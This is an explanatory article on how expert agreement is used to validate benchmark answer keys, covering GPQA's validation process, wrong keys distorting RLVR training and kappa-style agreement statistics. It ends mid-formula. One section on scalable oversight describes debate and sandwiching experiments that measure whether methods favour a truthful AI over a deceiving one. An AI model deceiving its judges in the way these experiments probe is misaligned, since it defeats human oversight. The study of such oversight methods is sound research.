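# Agreement among human experts as a check on benchmark answers, and how to supervise AI when that check fails

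## Why benchmark answers need checking, and what scalable oversight means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring responses, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Most benchmarks come with an answer key. On difficult subjects, the key's author is usually a specialist whose work only another specialist can check. Benchmark makers therefore often pay several experts to answer or review the same question, and treat their agreement as evidence that the key's answer is right.

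This procedure matters more now that AI systems often do better than the people who checked the questions. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the usual kind of reasoning benchmark obsolete. Such a benchmark consists of text questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer, in a few hours, better than a machine can. In 2022, when a model's answer differed from the answer key, it was usually safe to assume that the model was wrong, but that assumption is much less safe today.

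*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning that the final answer must equal the one in the answer key. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact matching doesn't check the reasoning, so a response that differs from the key is marked wrong even if the key is the one in error.

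A label is the value that a person or a model attaches to an item, such as "spam" for an email or "C" for a multiple-choice question. An answer key is the set of labels that a benchmark's makers have decided to trust. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists "reference", "gold" and "ground truth" as equivalent terms, but "ground truth" is too strong a name for an answer key. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reserves it for the true value of the thing being labelled, which may be unknown or contested. In practice, teams use a substitute, either a "gold" label, often from an expert, or a "silver" label, which is whatever most labellers chose.

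A validator is someone other than a question's author who answers or reviews the question to test its key. The key error rate is the share of questions whose keyed answer is wrong or whose wording does not allow a single answer.

### Three uses of an answer key

The most familiar use of benchmark answers is to score models, and a small number of bad questions can greatly change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, moved from third lowest to second place after other researchers revised the set.

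Wrong answer keys do more damage as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the points a model loses. If 5% of a benchmark's keyed answers are wrong, a model that gives the true answer to all of those questions loses 5 points. That is 5 of the 40 points lost by a model that scores 60%, and 5 of the 6 lost by one that scores 94%.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed how large the effect can be on expert-written material. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks. Their cleanest comparison is on CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions in condensed matter theory. The auditors repaired the wording or the answer of 29 questions, dropped one, and ran the same grader before and after. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On some of the other benchmarks, the auditors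 looked for flaws only among questions that the model had failed at every attempt. This left in flawed questions on which the model happened to match the answer key, so the gains there are harder to interpret.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong when the key is right. The same auditors found a case where a model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6) and the key listed it as (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the automatic grader failed to match them and gave no credit.

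An answer key can also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a question many times, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, describes how the model puts its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a fixed rule can check it. Barber and Denain write in an Epoch AI newsletter that this kind of training has become central at the leading AI companies. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments for it.

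What a wrong key does in training is easiest to see in the formula. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at one question, and each attempt i receives a reward R_i of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The training signal for that attempt is its advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question. 12 reach the true answer, and the other 4 make the same mistake as the answer key. Only those 4 are rewarded, so the mean reward is 0.25. The mistaken attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the correct ones about −0.6, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer, which it had reached in most of its attempts.

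Earlier experiments had suggested that models learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the "wrong" answers in one of those experiments and found that at least 16% of them were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one, and some answers were right but in an unexpected format. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained a model on only the answers that really were wrong. It did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than the same model trained on clean answers, and no better than a model rewarded merely for putting something in the answer box. Ordinary human mistakes also made training worse. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of 600 sampled training questions from BIRD, where the task is to turn a plain question into a database query,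 and training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

Researchers who study oversight also need an answer key to check whether a supervision method led someone to the truth.

### What scalable oversight means

Most supervision of AI systems relies on a person who can tell a good output from a bad one. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to work when the person can't reliably do this unaided. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes definitions from 2016 and 2022. In the 2016 definition, the problem is how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively, so human judgement is sound but scarce. The 2022 definition, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most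 of the skills a task requires. In that case, human judgement itself may not be good enough, and adding more of it doesn't obviously help.

Debate is one of the best-known proposals. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a model, decides which answer to accept. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Researchers need an answer key to test this, because they compare how often the judge reaches the correct answer after a debate with how often the judge gets there alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, compares judges who hear a debate or a joint deliberation with a "naive judge" who receives no help. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures how far a method favours an AI system that tells the truth over one that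 deceives, which also requires knowing which answer is true.

These experiments need questions of a rather particular kind: experts must be able to answer them, and non-experts must not. If the judge could answer alone, there would be nothing for the method to improve, and the result would tell us little about supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. If the experts couldn't answer either, there would be no way to distinguish a judge who had found the truth from one who had fallen for a fluent argument. A non-expert with an unreliable but knowledgeable AI assistant is in roughly the position that everybody may occupy with future systems, except that here an expert can mark the result afterwards. (This is the idea behind "sandwiching", the experimental design that Bowman and colleagues adopted.)

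Finding participants who meet the condition is hard. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each of two tasks and then excluded one from each group. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions across many subjects, the excluded participant scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four, which was too high to count as a non-expert in the experiment.

The same experiment used the two benchmarks' existing labels instead of live experts. This is cheaper, and reasonable for a first attempt, but any mistake in the answer key distorts the evaluation of the method. If the key marks a false answer as correct, a judge who rejects a bad argument for that answer is recorded as misled, and an AI system that argued well for it is recorded as honest. In pilot runs, participants' attempts at MMLU did reveal recurring formatting errors, and the benchmark's maintainers then fixed the most systematic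 ones.

Experiments that need experts to mark the results can only cover questions those experts can judge, but scalable oversight is meant to work on questions they can't. There is also little practical experience to draw on, since *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Why experts disagree

When two qualified people give different answers to the same question, sometimes one of them has made a slip. For example, two geneticists might be asked how many chromosomes a normal human sperm cell carries. One writes 23. The other reads too quickly, takes the question to be about ordinary body cells, and writes 46. The question is clear and the fact is settled, so the second geneticist would withdraw the answer on a second look.

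In other cases the fault lies in the question or its answer key. Suppose two doctors are given the question "A patient's blood glucose is 7.2 mmol/L. Is this in the diabetic range?" One assumes that the patient has been fasting and answers yes, while the other assumes that the patient ate two hours ago and answers no. Both are right given their assumptions, and rechecking won't resolve the disagreement because the question doesn't specify when the patient last ate. If the word "fasting" were added but the key remained "no", the doctors would agree with each other and disagree with the key. The two faults therefore look different in the data, but the remedy for both is to repair the item.

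The remaining possibility is that the field hasn't settled the question. Suppose two archaeologists are asked for the main cause of the collapse of the Bronze Age palace states around 1200 BC. One, who studies ancient pollen, says drought, and the other, who excavates burnt cities, says war. Both understand the question the same way, have answered carefully, and know the other's evidence. An answer key that accepts only one of these answers reflects its author's side of an unsettled debate.

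Harvey and colleagues offer a finer classification, based on 132 publications and ten interviews with people who run or do labelling. They distinguish error (the labeller didn't follow the instructions), ambiguity (the instructions don't determine the answer), impossibility (the item lacks the necessary information), subjectivity (the answer depends on personal values or beliefs) and identity (the wrong sort of labeller, such as an AI system asked to supply human preferences). The geneticist's slip is an error in this sense, and the glucose question is an example of impossibility. The archaeologists' disagreement fits less well. Subjectivity is the nearest category, but they differ over how to weigh evidence, and new evidence could in principle settle the matter. The poor fit may be partly because classifications of this kind were developed for material other than scientific evidence. *Beyond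 Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on labeller disagreement, describes an earlier scheme that researchers had tested on offensive language, where subjectivity was the main cause.

Misjudging why labellers disagree does harm. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated every item with low agreement as a labeller's mistake, rejected the work of large numbers of people and refused to pay them. If the items were ambiguous, this was unfair and also useless, since the next group of labellers would disagree as well. Asking the same person the same question some weeks later can help tell a slip from the other causes, because careless mistakes tend to recur less often than a settled reading or a considered opinion. Harvey and colleagues note that just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language processing reported such a check.

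### Agreement as a stand-in for correctness

An answer key can't be checked against a list of true answers because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, if such a list existed there would be no reason to pay anyone for labels. The remaining check is whether people agree, which requires only two people and the same set of questions. In its simplest form, inter-annotator agreement is how often they independently give the same label.

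A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two people who work separately and make unrelated mistakes will seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. If their answers match, the most likely explanation is that both of them know the right one. This reasoning depends on their mistakes being unrelated. People who misread an instruction in the same way, or who learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, will also agree with each other. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew this and pursued high agreement anyway, because outsiders expect to see it before they trust a set of labels.

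The problem is worse for hard questions. They have more steps and more unstated assumptions, so there are more ways to make a mistake. Fewer people are qualified to check them, and those people are likely to have trained in the same places and read the same papers. A validator who can't derive the answer in the time available may guess, or defer to the question writer's explanation if it looks plausible.

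Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp when success is checkable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy when the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. Most can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that people tend to make the same mistakes. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves must travel through. If a physics benchmark in 1880 had included a question about the aether, several well-qualified experts could have checked the answer and agreed on a wrong one.

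Benchmark answer keys are rarely tested the way scientific theories are. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to give up the aether. Truong and colleagues observe that most benchmarks are revised little after release, because checking thousands of specialised questions by hand costs too much.

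## How several experts validate one question

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, released in November 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that clever non-specialists would struggle even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual summary of human scores. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34% after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. Guessing would score 25%. Most published model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The best model now scores 96.3% on this subset, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

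GPQA's lead author, David Rein, described the checking process in an NYU blog post after Twitter users pointed out a mistake in one of the questions. Two experts in the field and three non-experts normally worked on each question, in addition to the person who wrote it.

### Recruiting and paying the specialists

GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, not counting Rein's own salary, and its contributors earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein roughly estimates 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each expert validator and 20 for each non-expert, for a total of two hours, or about $200 per question. Giving both expert validators an hour instead of 15 minutes would add about $150. Recruiting is also a limit, because the people who know most about a subject usually have good jobs already and don't need the extra income.

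A validator's specialty matters as much as their level of expertise. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a technical report on an AI model built at Thomson Reuters, warn that "qualified" often means qualified in one narrow specialty. A good cardiologist may not be competent to label oncology questions. A wrong answer from a validator outside the specialty looks the same as a wrong answer caused by a bad question, and a lucky guess looks the same as confirmation that the question is good. Letting validators decline questions reduces both problems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of expert-checked solutions for research on oversight, passed a question to someone else when a validator said they didn't know enough about it.

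The way a project pays people affects what they report. GPQA offered its non-experts large bonuses for correct answers, and Rein thinks this is partly why they spent over 35 minutes on a question. But until someone has tested the answer key, a "correct" answer is just one that matches the key. Suppose a project paid its expert validators the same way, and a validator works out that the answer is C but knows of a common mistake that leads to B. If the validator thinks there is a 60% chance that the author made this mistake, answering B is more likely to earn the bonus. If the author did make it, the project will record that an expert confirmed a wrong answer.

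Fixed pay removes that temptation, but also the reward for working harder. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark on the logical quality of research reports, used a rate of about $28 per item, set in advance and unaffected by how people labelled the item. Pay can also influence the people who write the questions. Authors paid only for questions that pass validation have a reason to defend doubtful ones, and a bonus for questions that non-experts get wrong rewards obscure wording as well as real difficulty.

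### Writing the question and answering it blind

Whoever writes a GPQA question also supplies the answer options, the answer they consider correct and an explanation of why it is correct. Writing the explanation can reveal a gap in the writer's reasoning, and it gives later reviewers more to examine than the letter of the chosen option. It does little to catch misconceptions, because a writer who believes something false can still explain it coherently.

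Another expert in the field then answers the question without seeing the key. This step, called blind answering, is the most informative in the procedure. If the question leaves out an assumption, the validator may make a different one from the author and choose a different option. If the author made an algebraic mistake, a validator who does the algebra correctly won't reproduce it. But a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong, because the questions are hard, the validator has less time than the author had, and, as Rein notes, even experts in the same subfield don't all know the same things.

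A match can also be misleading. A validator who guesses among four options matches the answer key a quarter of the time on average, and one who reasons wrongly may still choose the right letter. Rein guesses that such false agreement is rare in GPQA but has not measured it. The only way Rein can think of to measure it is for question writers and validators to discuss each question and see whether they understood it in the same way.

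Showing reviewers the answer from the start takes less time than having them answer blind. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a science benchmark from OpenAI, used this method. Independent experts read each question together with its answer (or scoring rubric) and its explanation. When a reviewer disagreed with the question's author, the two either reached a consensus or discarded the question. The benchmark's research tasks are meant to take at least three to five hours each, so having two people solve every one blind would have taken a great deal of expert time. Reading the explanation also lets a reviewer notice bad reasoning behind a correct answer, which blind answering misses.

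But looking for a fault in somebody's argument is a different task from working out the answer, and it is easier to do badly without noticing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, calls a doctor's approval an "endorsement" if the doctor saw the machine's verdict first. An endorsement means that "a clinician checked and did not object". If the doctor judged without seeing the verdict, the study calls the result a "measurement".

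Recchia and colleagues collected some evidence of both kinds. They gave GPQA Diamond to 20 new expert validators, 17 of whom had PhDs, along with step-by-step solutions that a model had adapted from the question writers' explanations. The researchers marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable because the new validators disagreed with the question writers. For several of those seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt. The 3.5% rate is reassuring, but the new validators had the intended answers in front of them.

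Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions from MedQA without seeing the answer key. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the keyed answer. The hidden key is not the only likely reason for the difference. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that GPT-4 tended to miss, and many of the clinicians had trained in Britain, while the questions assume American practice.

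The blinding was also incomplete, because the clinicians could see GPT-4's answer, which was usually wrong. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model did poorly on these questions. One clinician, who answered all 319, matched the key on 45.6% of questions before the warning and 57.6% afterwards. The other clinicians' rates didn't change, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that at least one clinician had been relying on GPT-4's answers.

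### Revision and a second expert

After answering, the first GPQA validator commented on the question, and the author could then revise it to fix any ambiguous wording. The first validator couldn't test the revised version, because they had learned the intended answer and perhaps helped to rewrite the question. A second expert, who hadn't seen the question before, tested it instead.

GPQA's questions were revised only once, before the second expert reviewed them, so a fault that the second expert found stayed in. This happened with the question that drew the complaints on Twitter. It concerned Kraus operators, mathematical objects that describe how a process such as noise changes a quantum state. The first validator wrote "I made a careless mistake, indeed", added that a solver could have found the answer by ruling out the other options, and liked the question. The second pointed out that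 the question was badly phrased, because a process has Kraus operators and a state does not. Rein says that one of the formulas in the question was also wrong.

Even so, a physicist who contacted Rein could tell which option was meant. Experts can agree on the answer to a question that contains mistakes, as long as the intended meaning is still clear. Such mistakes may do little harm to a model's score, but agreement on an answer choice is weaker evidence about the question as a whole than it first appears. In this case, one of the two agreeing experts had apparently reached the answer only in retrospect.

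### Non-experts with web access

The three non-experts serve as a control group. They are capable people working outside their own fields, with a search engine and a financial incentive. If they do well, the question probably has a searchable answer, or its wording reveals the answer. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random among the four options, their score of 34% would mean that they knew about 12% of the answers, since 12% plus a quarter of the remaining 88% is 34%. The gap between the two groups' scores makes GPQA suitable for experiments on scalable oversight.

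The control group provides almost no evidence about whether the key is right. Suppose the true answer to a question is A and the key says D. A non-expert who spends half an hour on it and answers A is marked wrong, which makes the question look harder than it is. Selecting questions that non-experts get "wrong" therefore easily lets in bad keys, and only the expert validators can catch them. Adversarial filtering, which Wang and colleagues used for part of their selection, has the same problem because it keeps only the questions that current AI models get "wrong".

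### The rule for keeping a question

Published accounts differ slightly on how a question qualified for GPQA Diamond. *Sanity Checks* says both experts had to answer correctly and most of the non-experts had to answer incorrectly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also says both experts answered correctly. Rein describes a looser rule for the experts, under which either both were right or one was right and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Under that rule, a Diamond question may have only one expert who independently matched its answer key and another who admitted a mistake.

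The rule also affects measured human performance, because selecting questions that validators got right raises the validators' score on the subset. Under the strict rule, their score would be 100%. Under Rein's rule, it could range from 50% to 100%, depending on how many questions got in through an admission. A fair human baseline for Diamond would need experts who had no part in selecting its questions.

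Sources differ on the expert baseline and on which questions it covers. Artificial Analysis attaches the 65% figure to the Diamond questions, but Rein says it covers all the questions the team collected, before any filtering. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives an expert baseline of 69.7% next to its Diamond results, and Wang and colleagues give 70%. A claim that a model has "passed human experts" could therefore refer to different people answering different questions. This hardly changes the conclusion now that models score above 90%, but it mattered when they scored around 70%.

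Any errors the rule missed also carry over into later research. The *Auditing* paper, which looks for mislabelled questions in many benchmarks, treats GPQA's answer keys as correct for its main comparison, on the grounds that non-experts can't reliably settle disputes about them.

### Where the 74% comes from

Reports of GPQA often give a second expert score, 74%, next to the 65%. *Sanity Checks* explains it as the score after leaving out questions that the experts later recognised as flawed. Rein instead says that the experts recognised flaws in their own answers. The team read the validators' responses and found that in 25% of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the author, the validator had explained how their mistake came about. The team counted those cases as agreement.

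The arithmetic supports Rein. Out of every 100 expert answers, 65 matched the key and 35 didn't. Adding a quarter of those 35, about 9, to the 65 gives 74%. Removing 9 flawed questions from the count instead would give 65 out of 91, or 71%.

So the 74% combines two kinds of evidence. The 65 answers came from people who hadn't seen the key, and the other 9 came from people who had given a different answer but accepted the author's after learning what the author intended. Many of these concessions must be genuine. An expert who writes "I dropped a factor of two in the third line" has identified an error that anyone can check, and would probably have found it with another ten minutes.

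Other concessions are weaker evidence. Suppose a chemistry question doesn't specify the temperature, and the author's explanation assumes room temperature while the validator assumed the mixture was boiling. After reading the explanation, the validator decides that room temperature was the obvious assumption and reports having made a mistake. The question was at fault, but the mistake is recorded as the validator's. Or the explanation may contain an error that the validator, who is tired and has already been wrong once, fails to spot. In both cases the validator's second opinion is no longer independent, because it comes partly from the author whose answer is being tested.

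The adjustment is also one-sided, because it can only raise the agreement rate. It counts a mismatch as agreement when the validator admits a slip, but it still counts a match as agreement when the validator reached the right letter by luck or bad reasoning. Checking the reasoning behind a sample of the matches as well would be more balanced.

Rein treats the 74% as an estimate of the share of unfiltered questions that are sound, and so as a rough ceiling for model scores. Once a model's score passes it, further gains may come from predicting the question writers' mistakes instead of from knowing more science. Counting only the blind matches would lower the ceiling to 65%, and false agreement could put the true figure lower still. The true figure could also be higher, because some of the remaining 26 mismatches were surely validators' errors that nobody admitted. For the Diamond subset, Rein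 expects the share of sound questions to be between 74% and 100%, and probably near the top. The later finding of seven unreliable questions in 198 fits that guess, though those reviewers had seen the answers.

More recent projects keep the two kinds of evidence apart by recording a blind answer before revealing the intended one. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed validators two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a deliberately added flaw, and asked which was sounder. The validators then learned which version had been altered and what its flaw was supposed to be, and judged whether the item was valid. They accepted 166 of 210 items. Because the sample overrepresented hard cases, Ebadian and colleagues reweighted it and estimated that 86% of the benchmark is valid.

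That 86% is an endorsement rate, and each item had only one reviewer. Even after seeing the intended answer, experts rejected or doubted 44 items, mostly because they agreed that the experiment had changed but not that the change clearly made it worse.

*ChemExplain* (2026) also had experts answer each question before seeing the supporting evidence, then rate the question. All 600 questions in its expert sample passed the acceptance threshold. They may all have been good, but because every question passed, the experts' blind answers would be more useful than the ratings for finding bad questions.

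### Labelling before discussion

Once experts have answered separately, they can learn from talking to each other. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to finding errors in an AI model's reasoning. Three annotators read the model's step-by-step solution to a science or logic problem and look for the first faulty step, or report that there is none. They look only for the first because a later step that builds on an error is hard to judge by itself. The solutions average nearly 14 steps, so two people who guess will seldom pick the same one, and a match is more informative than on a four-option question.

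Annotators also write down why the step is wrong. If the three don't all agree, each one sees the others' choices and reasons, and either accepts them or writes a rebuttal. They then read the rebuttals and decide whether to change their minds. If all three still give different answers, the solution is dropped. In the finished benchmark, the three annotators are unanimous on between 72% and 92% of solutions, depending on the subject. Sun and colleagues take the high share of unanimous labels as a sign that the cross-checking works. The share may also be high because some annotators persuaded others, and a label that became unanimous during the exchange rests on fewer independent judgements than one that was unanimous at the start.

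About 15% of the material was discarded, including solutions in which the annotators found no error but whose final answer differed from the reference answer. Discarding these solutions keeps the data consistent but loses useful evidence, because if several people can find no error in a solution that contradicts the reference answer, the reference answer may be wrong.

Chen and colleagues recommend a workflow in which the order of the steps matters most. Experts first independently label a small practice batch, chosen to include awkward cases. They then discuss their differences, and the organisers rewrite the instructions. Next, the experts label the full set, again independently, and the organisers calculate agreement before anyone talks. The experts then discuss only the disputed items. If two experts remain deadlocked, a neutral expert decides, so that the label doesn't go to "whoever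 argues longer".

Discussing only the items on which experts disagree takes less time than discussing all of them, and the discussion can't inflate the agreement figure because agreement is measured beforehand. But if every expert makes the same mistake on an item, that item is not reviewed again.

Unlike GPQA, both designs treat the participants as equals. In GPQA, the author already has an answer and a written explanation when a validator disagrees, so only the validator can concede unless the author agrees to revise. With three annotators, nobody's answer is the official one at the start. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, has the author of each task review its solutions, but because of the author's special position, it excludes those reviews when it calculates how reliable the graders are.

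The number of experts involved can be a poor guide to the number of independent judgements. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, one expert reviews every record, another sees only those that need more attention, and a third settles disagreements. The benchmark's documentation says that this isn't three independent annotations of every record, and its makers had a separate sample of 760 records labelled twice from scratch. It would have been true to say only that three experts had reviewed the data, but readers wouldn't have known that most of the labels might have rested on one person's reading.

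## How agreement is measured

Raw agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way. If two validators choose the same option on 130 of 200 questions, their raw agreement is 65%.

A percentage agreement can describe how often two experts agree with each other or how often an expert agrees with the answer key. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that researchers often call agreement between two raters "reliability" and agreement with a gold standard "validity". Expert-written benchmarks usually report agreement with the key as "expert accuracy". GPQA's 65% is an example. Calling this figure "validity" overstates it, because the key is one question writer's answer, which the validators are supposed to be testing.

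How often validators agree with the answer key can differ greatly from how often they agree with each other. Suppose two validators each match the key on 65% of four-option questions, and their misses are independent and fall evenly on the other three options. They both match the key on 42% of questions (0.65 × 0.65) and choose the same wrong option on another 4%, so they agree with each other on only 46%. But if they learned the same things and choose the same wrong answers, they agree with each other on every question and still match the key on 65%. Readers need each validator's answer to each question to distinguish these cases, because the accuracy is the same in both.

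### Correcting for guesses

Some matches are luck. Chance-corrected agreement measures how far people got from the level that guessing would produce towards perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. With four options, chance agreement with the key is 25%, so GPQA's human scores become:

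- experts, 65%: (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.53
- experts, counting admitted mistakes as agreement, 74%: (0.74 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.65
- non-experts, 34%: (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12

The experts' raw score is about twice that of the non-experts, but their corrected score is more than four times as high. The 0.65 is hard to interpret because it includes answers that validators conceded after seeing the author's answer, and conceding doesn't involve guessing among four options. The correction also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess blindly. If experts could always rule out two options, they would have a 50% chance of guessing right, and a score of 65% would correct to only 0.30.

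Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, has the same form but estimates chance agreement from the labels that the two raters actually used:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. To find P_e, one multiplies the two raters' rates of using each label and adds the products. If one reviewer calls 80% of keys valid and the other 70%, P_e is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. For agreement with a four-option key that uses each letter equally often, P_e is always 0.25, and kappa gives the same results as the calculation above.

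### Why 90% agreement can give a negative kappa

Validators may also judge the key directly. Suppose two reviewers mark 100 keyed answers as valid or invalid, with these results:

| | Second reviewer: valid | Second reviewer: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: valid | 90 | 5 |
| First reviewer: invalid | 5 | 0 |

The two reviewers' raw agreement is 90%. Each reviewer passed 95 of the 100 answer keys, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

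The two reviewers agreed on 90 of the 100 keys, all of which both had passed. If each had rejected five keys at random, without reading them, they would have agreed on 90.5 on average. Because each passed 95, they had to agree on at least 90. The review was meant to find bad keys, and they rejected none of the same ones.

Shankar and Bangdiwala analyse this table alongside another that also has 90% raw agreement, but in which the reviewers reject five keys in common and kappa is 0.44. When rejections are rare, small changes can affect kappa substantially. If the reviewers in the example had still rejected five keys each, but with one in common, kappa would have been 0.16 instead of −0.05.

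Many statisticians regard the low value as a defect of kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that the problem tends to appear once one category covers more than about 60% of items, and recommends Gwet's AC1 instead. For the table above, AC1's estimate of chance agreement is 9.5%, compared with kappa's 90.5%, which gives an AC1 of 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which is about 0.90 for the same table.

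These high values reflect how often a second reviewer would return the same verdict, which raw agreement already shows, but they are misleading as a measure of whether reviewers can find bad keys. Reporting agreement separately for each verdict, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in 1990, is clearer. The two reviewers issued 190 "valid" verdicts, of which 180 matched, and 10 "invalid" verdicts, none of which matched. Agreement is therefore 95% on "valid" verdicts and 0% on "invalid" ones.

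Lopsided ratings are common. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts rated an AI model's analyses of court judgments on five-point scales. AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, was at least 0.93 on every scale, even though the experts gave identical ratings only 64.3% of the time on one of them. Most ratings were near the top and AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, so the high values are weak evidence that the experts would agree on which analyses were bad.

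A validator can have high raw agreement with human judges and still miss most of the flawed items in a benchmark. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports an example from BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. AI validators agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the flawed pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%. Flawed pairs made up 5.5% of the set, so a validator that approved every pair would have had about the same raw agreement.

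### Why a kappa threshold doesn't transfer

Researchers often judge kappa by a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.61–0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) calls 0.60 an industry standard for strong agreement, but notes that many texts recommend 0.80.

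Any fixed threshold for kappa is a problem because kappa depends on the items as well as the raters. Suppose two reviewers each judge 95% of answer keys correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree 90.5% of the time, whatever the share of bad keys. If half the keys are bad, their kappa is 0.81, which is rated "almost perfect". If one key in twenty is bad, their kappa is 0.45, which is only "moderate" on the same scale. A project that required a kappa of at least 0.60 would therefore accept these reviewers if half the keys were bad but reject them if only one in twenty were.

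Kappa also depends on the number of possible labels. If two raters are each right 85% of the time, make mistakes independently and use all labels equally often, their kappa is 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. A kappa threshold set for a ten-option task is therefore too strict for yes-or-no verdicts by equally accurate raters.

In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers each made 200 yes-or-no grading decisions. They agreed on 94.5%, with a kappa of 0.82, which implies a chance agreement of about 69%. Chance agreement was lower than in the earlier example because the verdicts were less lopsided. Kappa was −0.05 in that example, though raw agreement was only 4.5 points lower.

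It is better to compare an agreement score with that of other raters on the same items than with a universal threshold. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, describes a proposal to obtain this benchmark by repeating the labelling. For an answer key, a new pair of experts would review the same questions.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa is for two people who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. If n people label item i, and n_ij of them choose label j, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs of people who agree:

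P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If two of three reviewers call a key valid and the third calls it invalid, one of the three pairs agrees, so P_i is 1/3. The average of P_i over all items replaces P_o in the kappa formula. P_e is the sum of p_j², where p_j is the share of all labels that fall in category j. Different people may label different items, but each item needs the same number of labels.

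Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have that restriction. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

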